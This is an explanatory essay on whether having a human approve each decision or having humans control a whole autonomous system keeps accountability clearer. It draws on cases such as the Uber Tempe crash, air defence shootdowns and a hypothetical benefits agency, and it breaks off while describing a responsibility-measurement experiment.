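# Human approval of each decision or control of the whole system: which keeps accountability clear?

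## What do in-the-loop oversight, global control and accountability mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, and makes the choices the task involves, without a person directing each step. Examples include missiles that steer themselves to their targets and software that picks out the welfare claims an agency should stop paying. Organisations keep such systems under human control in two main ways. They can require a person to approve or correct each decision before it takes effect, which engineers and regulators call having a human in the loop. Or people can set the system's purpose, limits and conditions of use, let it act by itself within them, and answer for its behaviour as a whole.

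Having a human in the loop is the more familiar idea in public debate, and accountability is a large part of its appeal. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites an IBM explainer's claim that human-in-the-loop methods help ensure that a person is accountable for what an AI system does. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks this reassurance is misplaced and wants the Department of Defense to stop judging AI by where a human stands in relation to a loop. One problem, he argues, is that people who use the phrase "human in the loop" rarely say what they mean by it.

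### The loop, and which loop

A loop is a decision cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output, acts on it and starts again. DiNapoli traces the phrase "in the loop" to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch set out a three-part version of this classification for robotic weapons, and much the same three categories are now used in medicine, finance and public administration.

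In-the-loop oversight means that a person approves or makes each of the system's decisions before it takes effect. For example, bank software flags a suspicious payment and waits for a clerk to confirm the block. With on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. The software blocks the payment at once, and an analyst can release it. When humans are out of the loop, the software blocks payments and nobody is watching. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, prefers the term "off the loop" and applies it only when no human can guide or override the system once it is running.

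A person may also be in the loop for different purposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three origins. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply corrections the model can learn from. Authorising an action bears most directly on who answers for it, since someone who corrects outputs for training may have authorised nothing.

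These labels mean little until someone specifies which loop they refer to. An essay in the magazine Providence uses the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the best course to intercept it. The same pilot using the same weapon is therefore in the loop for choosing the target and launching the missile, but out of the loop for choosing its course.

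The same is true of adaptive cruise control, DiNapoli's example. The driver who sets the speed and holds the wheel is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, but only on it if the loop covers just the management of speed and distance. Experts can classify the same arrangement very differently. The US Air Force plans uncrewed aircraft that take general orders from a nearby pilot. DiNapoli sees why one might place that pilot on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of it. At the other extreme, James Baker argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020) that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it, which would make the label apply to every system.

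Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think it matters where one draws the boundary of a system. They describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Management can treat the inspector as an outside check on the machine or as part of one system with a human in the loop. The inspector does the same work either way, but the choice can affect how the organisation manages the line. It also clearly affects accountability, because a faulty product is either a machine failure that the inspector missed or a failure of the system that includes the inspector.

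The labels also don't specify how well the human must do their part. An operator certifies each target for a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, but has so little time that some observers consider the operator out of the loop. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which DiNapoli quotes, lists nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including correcting errors, slowing things down and preserving a job. A person in any of these roles counts as being in the loop. For the comparison with global control, the loop therefore has to be the narrow one, around a single decision that affects a particular person or target, and the human has to approve that decision before it takes effect.

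### Global control

Global control is human control over a system's purpose, limits, conditions of use and continued operation, without approval of each decision. It is not an established term, and serves here as a label for an idea that goes by several names. Sean Welsh, quoted by Wood, distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) contrasts direct control, such as an operator's power to override, with indirect control, which concerns how far one can trust the system's performance. The paper finds a form of "control-by-design" in the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, which relies heavily on testing and verification before use.

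The nearest current phrase to global control is "over the loop", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. That usage is not universal either. A guidance card for the UK Ministry of Defence, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, describes a human over the loop as having strategic oversight but possibly less ability to intervene, or less information, than a human on the loop. Global control as defined above is much stronger than this because it includes the power to end the system's operation.

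Global control differs from the absence of control in what people did beforehand and what they can still do, although in both cases nobody approves individual decisions. Software that blocks bank cards with no analyst watching is out of the loop. It is also under global control if the bank has capped the number of blocks per day, checks a sample every week and can withdraw the software, but not if the bank installed it and forgot about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, liable to decay into rubber-stamping when volume is high, while over-the-loop control can handle high volume but detects harm to individuals late.

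Manheim and Homewood use "control" more narrowly, for operational measures that work before or during a system's use. They call governance and after-the-fact review "oversight". By their definitions, a programmed cap on card blocks is control and a weekly audit is oversight. Global control, as understood here, includes both. Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight can prevent harm only where someone also has control. An audit that finds a fault, for example, cannot prevent further harm if nobody can correct the system or switch it off.

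The debate on autonomous weapons drew attention to the question of how much control is enough, under the name "meaningful human control". Wood credits the term to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, who in 2013 urged the UK government to define such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* also credits Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion. By May 2014 it was a major theme at United Nations talks on these weapons, which the Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015) attributes partly to worry about an "accountability gap". Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) bases the idea on the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that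 a human who presses "fire" when a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory with two conditions: the system must respond to human reasons (tracking), and the outcome must be traceable to someone who understood the system (tracing). The United Nations experts now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". There is still no treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

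Meaningful human control is the kind and quality of control that people need to remain responsible for what an autonomous system does. This definition leaves open whether they must exercise that control case by case. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, while Wood argues that rules set in advance can be enough.

### Responsible in what sense?

"Responsible" has several meanings, which usually coincide but sometimes do not. A mechanic at a bus depot has role responsibility for the brakes because checking them is her job, whether or not anything goes wrong. A driver who skids on ice that nobody could have seen and knocks down a wall has causal responsibility for the damage because his driving helped cause it, though he did nothing wrong. A mechanic who notices a worn brake pad and signs the bus off anyway has moral responsibility for the crash that follows because it is fitting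 to blame her. The bus company has legal responsibility when a court orders it to pay for a driver's carelessness, even if its managers behaved impeccably.

Accountability, by contrast, is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify what happened to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences. After the crash, the depot manager must explain to the transport inspector how the bus came to be on the road and defend the checking routine. She may lose her post if the defence fails. She is clearly the person who must answer to the inspector, even if she never touched the bus and is not to blame because the mechanic hid the fault from her.

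Roff and Moyes describe accountability as a process that assigns responsibility or liability to human agents after the event. They add that it also works beforehand, because people who expect to face consequences adjust their conduct. In their view, primary accountability may lie with the people whose actions most directly tie the parts of a system together, but the organisations that produce the system must also bear some. This allows several parties to be accountable at once, but leaves open how to keep each from shifting blame to the others.

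Moral responsibility usually requires control over the outcome and some knowledge of what one was doing, and autonomous systems can weaken both. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when such a system directly causes a harm that nobody foresaw. The idea that nobody might be responsible goes back to Andreas Matthias, who argued in a 2004 paper that machines which learn from experience can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control, and that holding those people responsible would therefore be unjust. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

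Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), divide this into four problems:

- A *culpability gap* opens when nobody had the intention, knowledge or control that would make blame or punishment fair.
- A *moral accountability gap* opens when the people who build or use a system understand it too poorly to explain and justify to others what they did with it.
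- A *public accountability gap* is a similar failure before a public forum, as when an official cannot give citizens or a court a proper account of a decision.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists before any harm occurs. Designers, managers or users do not recognise what they ought to prevent, or lack the ability or the motive to prevent it.

Not everyone accepts that such gaps are real, or common. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract on how people assign blame, cites Sebastian Köhler and colleagues for the view that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the great majority of supposed gaps. On that view, someone who releases an unpredictable machine without proper precautions is to blame for doing so. The abstract also notes that the sceptics concede it can be very hard to find out who is to blame, and how much, when people work with complex systems.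 This concession matters for accountability, because knowing that somebody should answer in principle does little to help a wronged person who cannot find out who that is.

### The benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency has a system that reviews 80,000 cases a year and recommends stopping payment in 40,000 of them. One in twenty of those recommendations, or 2,000, is wrong. In design A, a caseworker approves every decision. In design B, a named director sets the rules the system applies, a limit on its errors, the audits that measure them and the conditions under which the system must stop, and nobody approves individual cases. The question under either design is who must answer when a family that qualifies for support wrongly loses its income.

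In design A the caseworker is causally responsible, because the payment would have continued without her approval. Her moral responsibility depends on what she knew and what she could have checked. It is less clear whether she is the one who must account for the error, since other people built the system, chose it and decided how she would work with it. In design B no one made an individual decision about the family. The director contributed to the error less directly, through the rules, but she accepted the duty to answer before it happened, and her questioners can hold her to the ceiling. If the ceiling is below 5 per cent, the system has exceeded it and she must explain why it is still running. If it is above 5 per cent, she must justify tolerating so many errors. She may find it difficult to tell this family why the system picked them.

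The claim under test is that in-the-loop oversight can make it less clear who is accountable than global control does. The claim is only that this can happen, so one well-run office where caseworkers answer for their approvals does not refute it. It is also about clarity, not accuracy, so design B could make accountability clearer and still harm more families if caseworkers in design A catch many of the 2,000 errors.

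The comparison is also unfair because only design B names a director as accountable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that without explicit accountability for each role, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. An agency could address that warning within design A by naming a director and keeping the caseworkers. If that were enough to make accountability clear, the fault would lie in careless organisation, not in in-the-loop oversight itself. The claim therefore needs a reason why approving each decision would itself make it less clear who is accountable.

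## How can a human in the loop make it less clear who is accountable?

The usual argument for having a person approve each decision is that it attaches a name to every outcome. In design A, for example, the benefits agency can look up which caseworker approved the decision to stop a family's payments. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a paper on governing algorithms, adds that with a human in the loop, people can trust that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake, which gives that person a reason to avoid mistakes.

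Besides a name, an inspector who asks about that family wants to know why the payments stopped and who could have prevented it. The approval step can make both harder to establish, in five ways that often occur together.

### Authority without the means to use it

Suppose the agency employs four caseworkers, each working seven hours a day for 220 days a year. With 80,000 cases a year, each caseworker decides about 90 cases a day, in less than five minutes each. She has the formal authority to reject any recommendation. But to check whether the system has confused two people with the same surname, she may need to telephone an employer, and she can't do that in five minutes.

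An approver can also lack information. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the response to the Notre-Dame Cathedral fire of April 2019. The alarm could not call the fire brigade, so a person had to confirm the fire first. The alarm message did not give the fire's exact location. The employee who received it was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent to check climbed to the attic of the building next door. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

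Other approvers have the time and the information but no real options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant chose. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Participants could also reject every action, but they hardly ever did, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

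This evidence concerns how responsible people feel in a task with no real victims, and it does not settle how responsible they are. It is also unclear whether participants attributed to the AI the responsibility they no longer felt. The paper's abstract reports that their views of the AI's responsibility did not change, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

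The approver's causal responsibility is clear in these cases, but her moral responsibility is unclear because she has little control or knowledge. The manager who decided that four caseworkers were enough also helped cause the error, but that decision doesn't appear in the family's file.

### Routine approval

A caseworker with enough time to check each recommendation may still not do so. She sees nineteen good recommendations to stop payment for every bad one. If she approves them all without reading them, she will be right 95 per cent of the time, and she will learn from experience that checking is rarely worth the effort.

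Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green (2021) reviews decades of research on it in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People, including experts, make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), add that people who supervise mostly autonomous systems get bored and often assume that the systems cannot fail.

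Overriding an algorithm can also cause problems. Green cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which leads to more detention, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Green's view, people are generally bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. But staff who used a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green's review appeared in 2022, so it predates the systems that agencies can buy today, but its main findings concern human attention and judgement, which have presumably changed less.

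Automation bias makes it hard to judge whether the caseworker was negligent. She could have opened the file and did not, but if nearly every competent person would develop the same habit in her job, the fault may lie with whoever designed the job. An inspector would need to know how other caseworkers perform under the same conditions, and the agency may never have measured that.

### What a signature records

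At the end of the year, the agency has a record of 80,000 decisions, each with a caseworker's name on it. One caseworker may have read a file for twenty minutes before approving, and another may have clicked after four seconds, but the two entries look the same unless the agency recorded more than the approval.

The law can encourage organisations to add a human who merely signs off on decisions. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that humans must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade because, read literally, they don't apply if an agency puts any human at the end of the process, even one who agrees to everything. The seven texts that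 ask for meaningful involvement try to close this loophole, but Green found that none of them defines the term precisely.

Courts and regulators are aware of the problem. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a bank relies on it heavily, even if bank staff make the final lending decision. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) asks whether the human involvement that EU technology law requires is meaningful or symbolic.

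A signature is good evidence that a caseworker was causally responsible for a decision, but poor evidence that they used their judgement. If the inspector asks why the family lost its income, she will find a name in the file but no reasons. She also can't be sure who made the decision. Officially it was the caseworker, but if the caseworker approves everything, the system in effect made it. Asking caseworkers to write down their reasons would help, provided they don't paste in the same sentence each time.

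### Everyone points to someone else

When the inspector asks the company that built the system about the error, the company can reply that the system only makes recommendations and that the agency's staff decide. The manager can say something similar. The caseworker can reply that her employer gave her the system, told her it was accurate and expected 90 decisions a day. All these statements may be true, but none explains why a family that qualified for support lost it.

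Developers and agencies often prepare this defence in advance. Northpointe, which developed a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, wrote that staff should be encouraged to override the tool's scores where appropriate. Allegheny County stressed that supervisors have full discretion over which reports of child neglect to pursue. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. Green quotes all of these and argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto junior staff. His evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than his evidence for this claim, which is mainly an inference about what organisations will do once they can blame a human.

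Chiodo and colleagues report that one of them advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. Developers told this adviser several times that a particular failure would be human error, not a fault in their technology, and that they were therefore not responsible for it. This is one adviser's recollection, without counts, but it is the attitude one would expect. The paper also describes a case from April 2025, when two men carried guns through an AI-powered security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The scanner flagged both men, but nobody then passed a metal detector over them. The first suggestion was that the staff doing the second check had made an error. But the scanner may also have raised so many false alarms that staff had stopped taking it seriously, in which case the scanner partly caused their error.

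This mechanism makes it unclear who owes the explanation, and it depends more than the others on the approval step itself. If no caseworker approved individual decisions, the dispute would have one fewer party, and the company would lose its most convenient excuse, that its system merely advises. But the company could still blame the director in design B for setting bad rules, and she could blame the company for selling her a bad system.

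### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a moral crumple zone, because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. She and a colleague developed the idea from court cases and official reports about aircraft autopilots. Over the decades, control had moved towards automated systems, but courts and the public continued to hold the pilot responsible. Elish found the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Accounts of the accident focused on the operators' errors, although the control room did not show them some of the failures elsewhere in the plant.

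Blaming the operator makes accountability less clear because she usually cannot explain why the system was built as it was or why the organisation thought it safe. Once she has taken the blame, the people who could explain these decisions are under less pressure to do so. The public gets a clear answer about who was at fault, but it may be wrong or incomplete.

The best-known recent example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

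The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, so for about four seconds its classification kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode.

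In 2019 the board concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its test drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

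Chiodo and colleagues present Vasquez as a scapegoat, and some of their account goes too far. They stress that a warning 0.2 seconds before impact gave her virtually no time to react. That is true, but her job was to watch the road, not to wait for a warning, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They also write that both criminal and civil liability fell on her and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any form. An earlier version of their paper mentioned only criminal liability, which is more accurate. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so it did face a financial consequence, although no court found it liable.

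The case is still a fair example of a moral crumple zone because the consequences fell so unevenly. Uber chose the software, disabled the automatic emergency braking and decided to rely on one person's attention, but only Vasquez, the person it put in the seat, was convicted of a crime. The case is weaker evidence that accountability became unclear, because investigators published a clear account of what each party had contributed. Vasquez was also on the loop rather than in it in the narrow sense, since the car did not wait for her approval. Her case bears on design A only because a caseworker who approves 90 recommendations a day has a similar problem with attention.

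### Air defence systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines air defence systems, in which the person is often closer to the decision. These systems detect and track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down, and at least 89 countries' armed forces use them. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied in detail how people worked with four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

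In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. In July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine with 298 people on board. In January 2020 an Iranian unit with a Tor system shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people.

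Bode and Watts argue that human control over targeting has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and the demands on them too great. Operators have also moved from controlling weapons to supervising them, as armed forces have handed one task after another to machines. Their role is now minimal but impossibly complex, since they do little most of the time and must then judge within moments whether the machine is right. Bode and Watts think this unintentionally sets operators up to fail. They think meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to go wrong, and what the situation outside is, and to be able to question the system's output.

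The Vincennes case shows how a human in the loop can make accountability less clear. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that the system had worked as designed and attributed the mistake largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Although the official explanation was human error, the Navy disciplined nobody, and less attention went to whether the ship's displays had made such an error likely.

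Bode and Watts chose the four systems because the systems had been involved in disasters, so the cases cannot show how often operators fail or how often they prevent a bad shot. The disasters also differ considerably, and automation probably did not contribute equally to all of them. More importantly for the comparison with global control, air defence systems already operate within set parameters and controlled environments, and these limits did not make up for the operators' weak position. Bode and Watts conclude that control at the moment of use is decisive, more so than control at earlier stages such as research and development. They therefore propose a better-equipped human in the loop, which is almost the opposite of relying on people who set limits in advance.

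### Three kinds of human in the loop

Chiodo and colleagues try to make the differences between such arrangements precise using computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Researchers in this field sometimes imagine a machine that can query an "oracle", an outside source whose answers it uses without any information about how the oracle reached them. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human in the loop as the oracle. They assume only that the machine has to work with whatever answer the human gives, even if it is inconsistent or wrong.

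They then distinguish three arrangements by how the human's answers can affect the result. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers would lead to different sets of possible outputs.

- In *trivial monitoring* the machine asks no real queries. It computes its output by itself, and the human can only let it proceed or stop it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, which means that it has an output for every input without any help.
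- In *endpoint action* the machine does some work, asks one real query and adopts the answer as its output. If x is the case file, q(x) the question the machine makes out of it and f the human's way of answering, the output is f(q(x)). This is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into a single question.
- In *involved interaction* the machine asks more than one real query, possibly without any fixed limit, and each question can depend on earlier answers. It asks q₁(x), receives the answer a₁, and uses both x and a₁ to choose q₂. This is a Turing reduction.

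With trivial monitoring, the benefits agency's system might propose stopping a payment, and the caseworker would click "proceed" or "halt". With endpoint action, the system might show her the evidence and let her choose to stop, reduce or continue the payment. With involved interaction, it might prompt her to say whether the family's lodger counts as part of the household, recalculate, and then prompt her about the rent.

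The boundaries are less firm than the mathematical definitions suggest. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, just over a million, so a long exchange can amount to a single final choice. The paper acknowledges this, and notes that people can answer twenty questions but cannot read a million options. A more serious problem is that the definitions do not count a halt as an output. In design A, a caseworker who halts a wrong recommendation saves a family's income, but her role would still count as trivial monitoring because she changed nothing in the computation. The classification measures a person's influence on the machine's calculation, which can differ greatly from her influence on what happens to people.

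The paper also sorts failures into five types by where they begin: in the machine, in the process and workflow, at the interface between human and machine, in the human, or in outside circumstances such as bad laws and social pressure. It finds all five in the Tempe case. The types are useful for accountability because they give an investigator places to look besides "human error", though they don't show how much weight to give each one. The list came from the work with start-ups and a comparison with earlier research, and the paper does not claim that it is complete.

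The paper's most ambitious claim is that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system's results and assigning legal responsibility for them. When a person makes one decision at the end, her contribution is easy to identify, but the machine's reasoning remains hidden. When the machine sends her many questions, each one reveals something about what it is doing, so the result is easier to explain. But every answer changes the machine's next question, and every question may change how she thinks about the case, so it is harder to tell whose contribution led to an error.

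The paper argues for this but does not prove it, and "unavoidable" is too strong. Its model of the machine is deterministic, so an auditor with a full log could change one of the caseworker's answers and run the machine again. The auditor could not know how the caseworker would have answered the new questions that followed, but this is a much smaller obstacle after two questions than after fifty. An organisation can also decide in advance who will be accountable for the outcome, whichever question turns out to have mattered.

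The trade-off would also complicate the claim that in-the-loop oversight blurs accountability, because it implies that the human's contribution is clearest when there is a single final approval. But this makes only causal responsibility clear. Accountability also requires an explanation, and according to the same argument, a single final approval provides the poorest one. In design A, the agency would know exactly who let the error through but have little idea why the system made it. Chiodo and colleagues do not want the law to punish the approver merely because her contribution is easy to see. They suggest that courts could look to British asbestos cases, in which several employers shared liability according to how much each had increased the worker's risk.

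### Bad design or a bad arrangement?

Defenders of in-the-loop oversight can reply that these criticisms apply only to bad versions of it. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), which presents the law professor Melanie Fink's research on public authorities, treats the human in the loop as a starting point more than a solution. A good agency would give caseworkers time, training, the relevant evidence and the freedom to disagree.

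Some people have done the job well. In 1983 a Soviet warning system told Stanislav Petrov, an officer on duty, that American missiles were on their way. Petrov knew the system could be wrong and correctly judged that it was malfunctioning. Leins and Kaspersen note that he had 30 minutes and the power to override the system, and doubt that someone in his position today would have either. The drone experiment is also encouraging, since people with only two options felt as responsible as people with six. Staff in Allegheny County also caught many errors.

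The reply works well against the first mechanism and fairly well against the fifth. Organisations choose how much time and information approvers get, and can protect them from taking the blame for other people's decisions. It works less well against routine approval. Training may reduce automation bias, but the more reliable a system becomes, the less reason people have to stay alert. Better records would help show whether anyone exercised judgement, but only if someone reads them.

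Good design is also expensive, and it sometimes defeats the purpose of the system. To give each of its 80,000 cases half an hour of attention, the agency would need about 26 caseworkers instead of four, and it may have bought the system to avoid employing that many. An air defence crew facing an incoming missile can't get more time at all. In the drone experiment, accuracy improved only in the group left with a single option, which also felt least responsible. The AI in that experiment never removed the right option, so narrowing the choice would improve accuracy less in real systems, but careless design is not the only reason performance conflicts with a real choice. It is hard to say how often organisations get the balance right. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, points to a lack of empirical knowledge about humans in the loop, although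 regulators increasingly rely on them.

The reply is weakest against the fourth mechanism. Even a careful caseworker with plenty of time shares the decision with a system that others built and chose, and her presence lets them say the decision was hers. If the agency adds a named director to design A, it can prevent this by also stating beforehand who answers for the system's error rate, who answers for the caseworkers' workload and what a caseworker must be able to justify. But accountability would then be clearer because named people had taken responsibility for the whole system, which design B requires from the start.

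## How much does the human in the loop contribute, and how much blame do they receive?

In design A the caseworker's name is on every decision, but she may have had little influence on most of them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's influence when she works with a machine. Their subject is causal responsibility, not blame. Psychologists have studied whom people blame when a person and a machine fail together. Comparing the two lines of research gives some idea of whether blame matches contribution.

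### A measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer treat the person and the machine as parts of one system that gathers information, analyses it, selects an action and carries it out. They ask how well an outsider who knew everything about the machine's side could predict what the whole system does. The person has added nothing if the outsider could always predict it, and the outcome depends entirely on her if knowing about the machine doesn't help.

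The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the system finally takes, and H(Z) is its entropy, which measures the total uncertainty about that action. The Y variables describe the automation. Y₁ to Yₘ are its measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The slash means "given", so the formula takes the uncertainty about Z that remains once the automation's variables are known and divides it by H(Z). The result lies between 0 and 1 and is an average over many decisions. It assumes that the behaviour of the person and the machine does not change over time, which is not true of a caseworker who is still learning or getting tired.

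The formula is simpler for design A because the caseworker has the last word. If Y is the system's recommendation and X is her decision, her share is H(X/Y) / H(X). The system recommends stopping payment in half of the 80,000 cases. Suppose she rejects 5 per cent of those recommendations, and also stops payment in 5 per cent of the cases where the system recommended continuing it. The departures in the two directions balance, so she stops payment in half of all cases and H(X) is one bit. Whatever the system recommends, she follows it with a probability of 0.95, so the remaining uncertainty is:

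−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

Her share is therefore about 0.29, although she changed only 5 per cent of the cases. The share is based on entropy, which measures how hard outcomes are to predict, not how many cases she decided. It is larger than 5 per cent because rare departures from the advice are hard to predict. If she departs in only 1 per cent of cases in each direction, her share falls to about 0.08.

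The number measures a caseworker's influence, not the quality of their judgement. Suppose the system is wrong in one in twenty of its recommendations to stop payments and one in twenty of its recommendations to continue them. A perfect caseworker would overrule only the errors, while a careless one might overrule the system just as often, but at random. Both would have a share of 0.29. But if the system wrongly proposed to stop payments to 2,000 families, the first caseworker would save the income of all of them, while the second would save about 100 and reverse about 1,900 correct recommendations to stop payments. A caseworker who tossed a coin for every case would have the maximum share of 1.

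The human's share also doesn't quite measure causation. If the caseworker always did the opposite of what the system recommended, she would change every outcome, but her share would be zero because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. The director in design B would also have a share of zero, since nobody departs from the system's output and her rules count as part of the automation. An agency can therefore use the share to find out whether the approval step in design A does anything, but not to choose between the two designs.

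### What determines the share

To see when a person contributes much, Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. They assume that the operator has some information of her own, knows how reliable the weapon is and makes the best use of both. Her share then falls as the weapon's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from other objects, increases, and rises as her own sensitivity increases. Her share is below 20 per cent when the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and close to zero when it is more than three times hers.

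The exception is when the operator and the designers disagree about which errors matter most. If the designers mainly feared missing a target and she mainly fears killing a civilian, she should rely on the weapon less, even if it is better at identifying targets than she is. When the weapon was three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement raised her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

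The model also gives the same share for in-the-loop and on-the-loop versions of the weapon. The in-the-loop version attacks an object it has classified as a target only if the operator authorises the attack, while the on-the-loop version attacks unless she aborts. She has the same information and the final word in both, so an ideal operator would make the same decisions.

This equality follows from the model's assumptions, and no experiment has established it here. The model ignores time, which is where the two versions differ most. An operator who looks away for five seconds delays an in-the-loop weapon but may fail to stop an on-the-loop one. The result does support the narrower point that the label "in the loop" does not indicate how much the person contributes.

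### What people contribute in the laboratory

Real people don't combine information as well as the ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the share of responsibility the model predicts with the share people actually took and how responsible they felt. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of short, intact items or longer, defective ones. The two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could be certain. A red or green indicator showed how an automated system had classified the same item.

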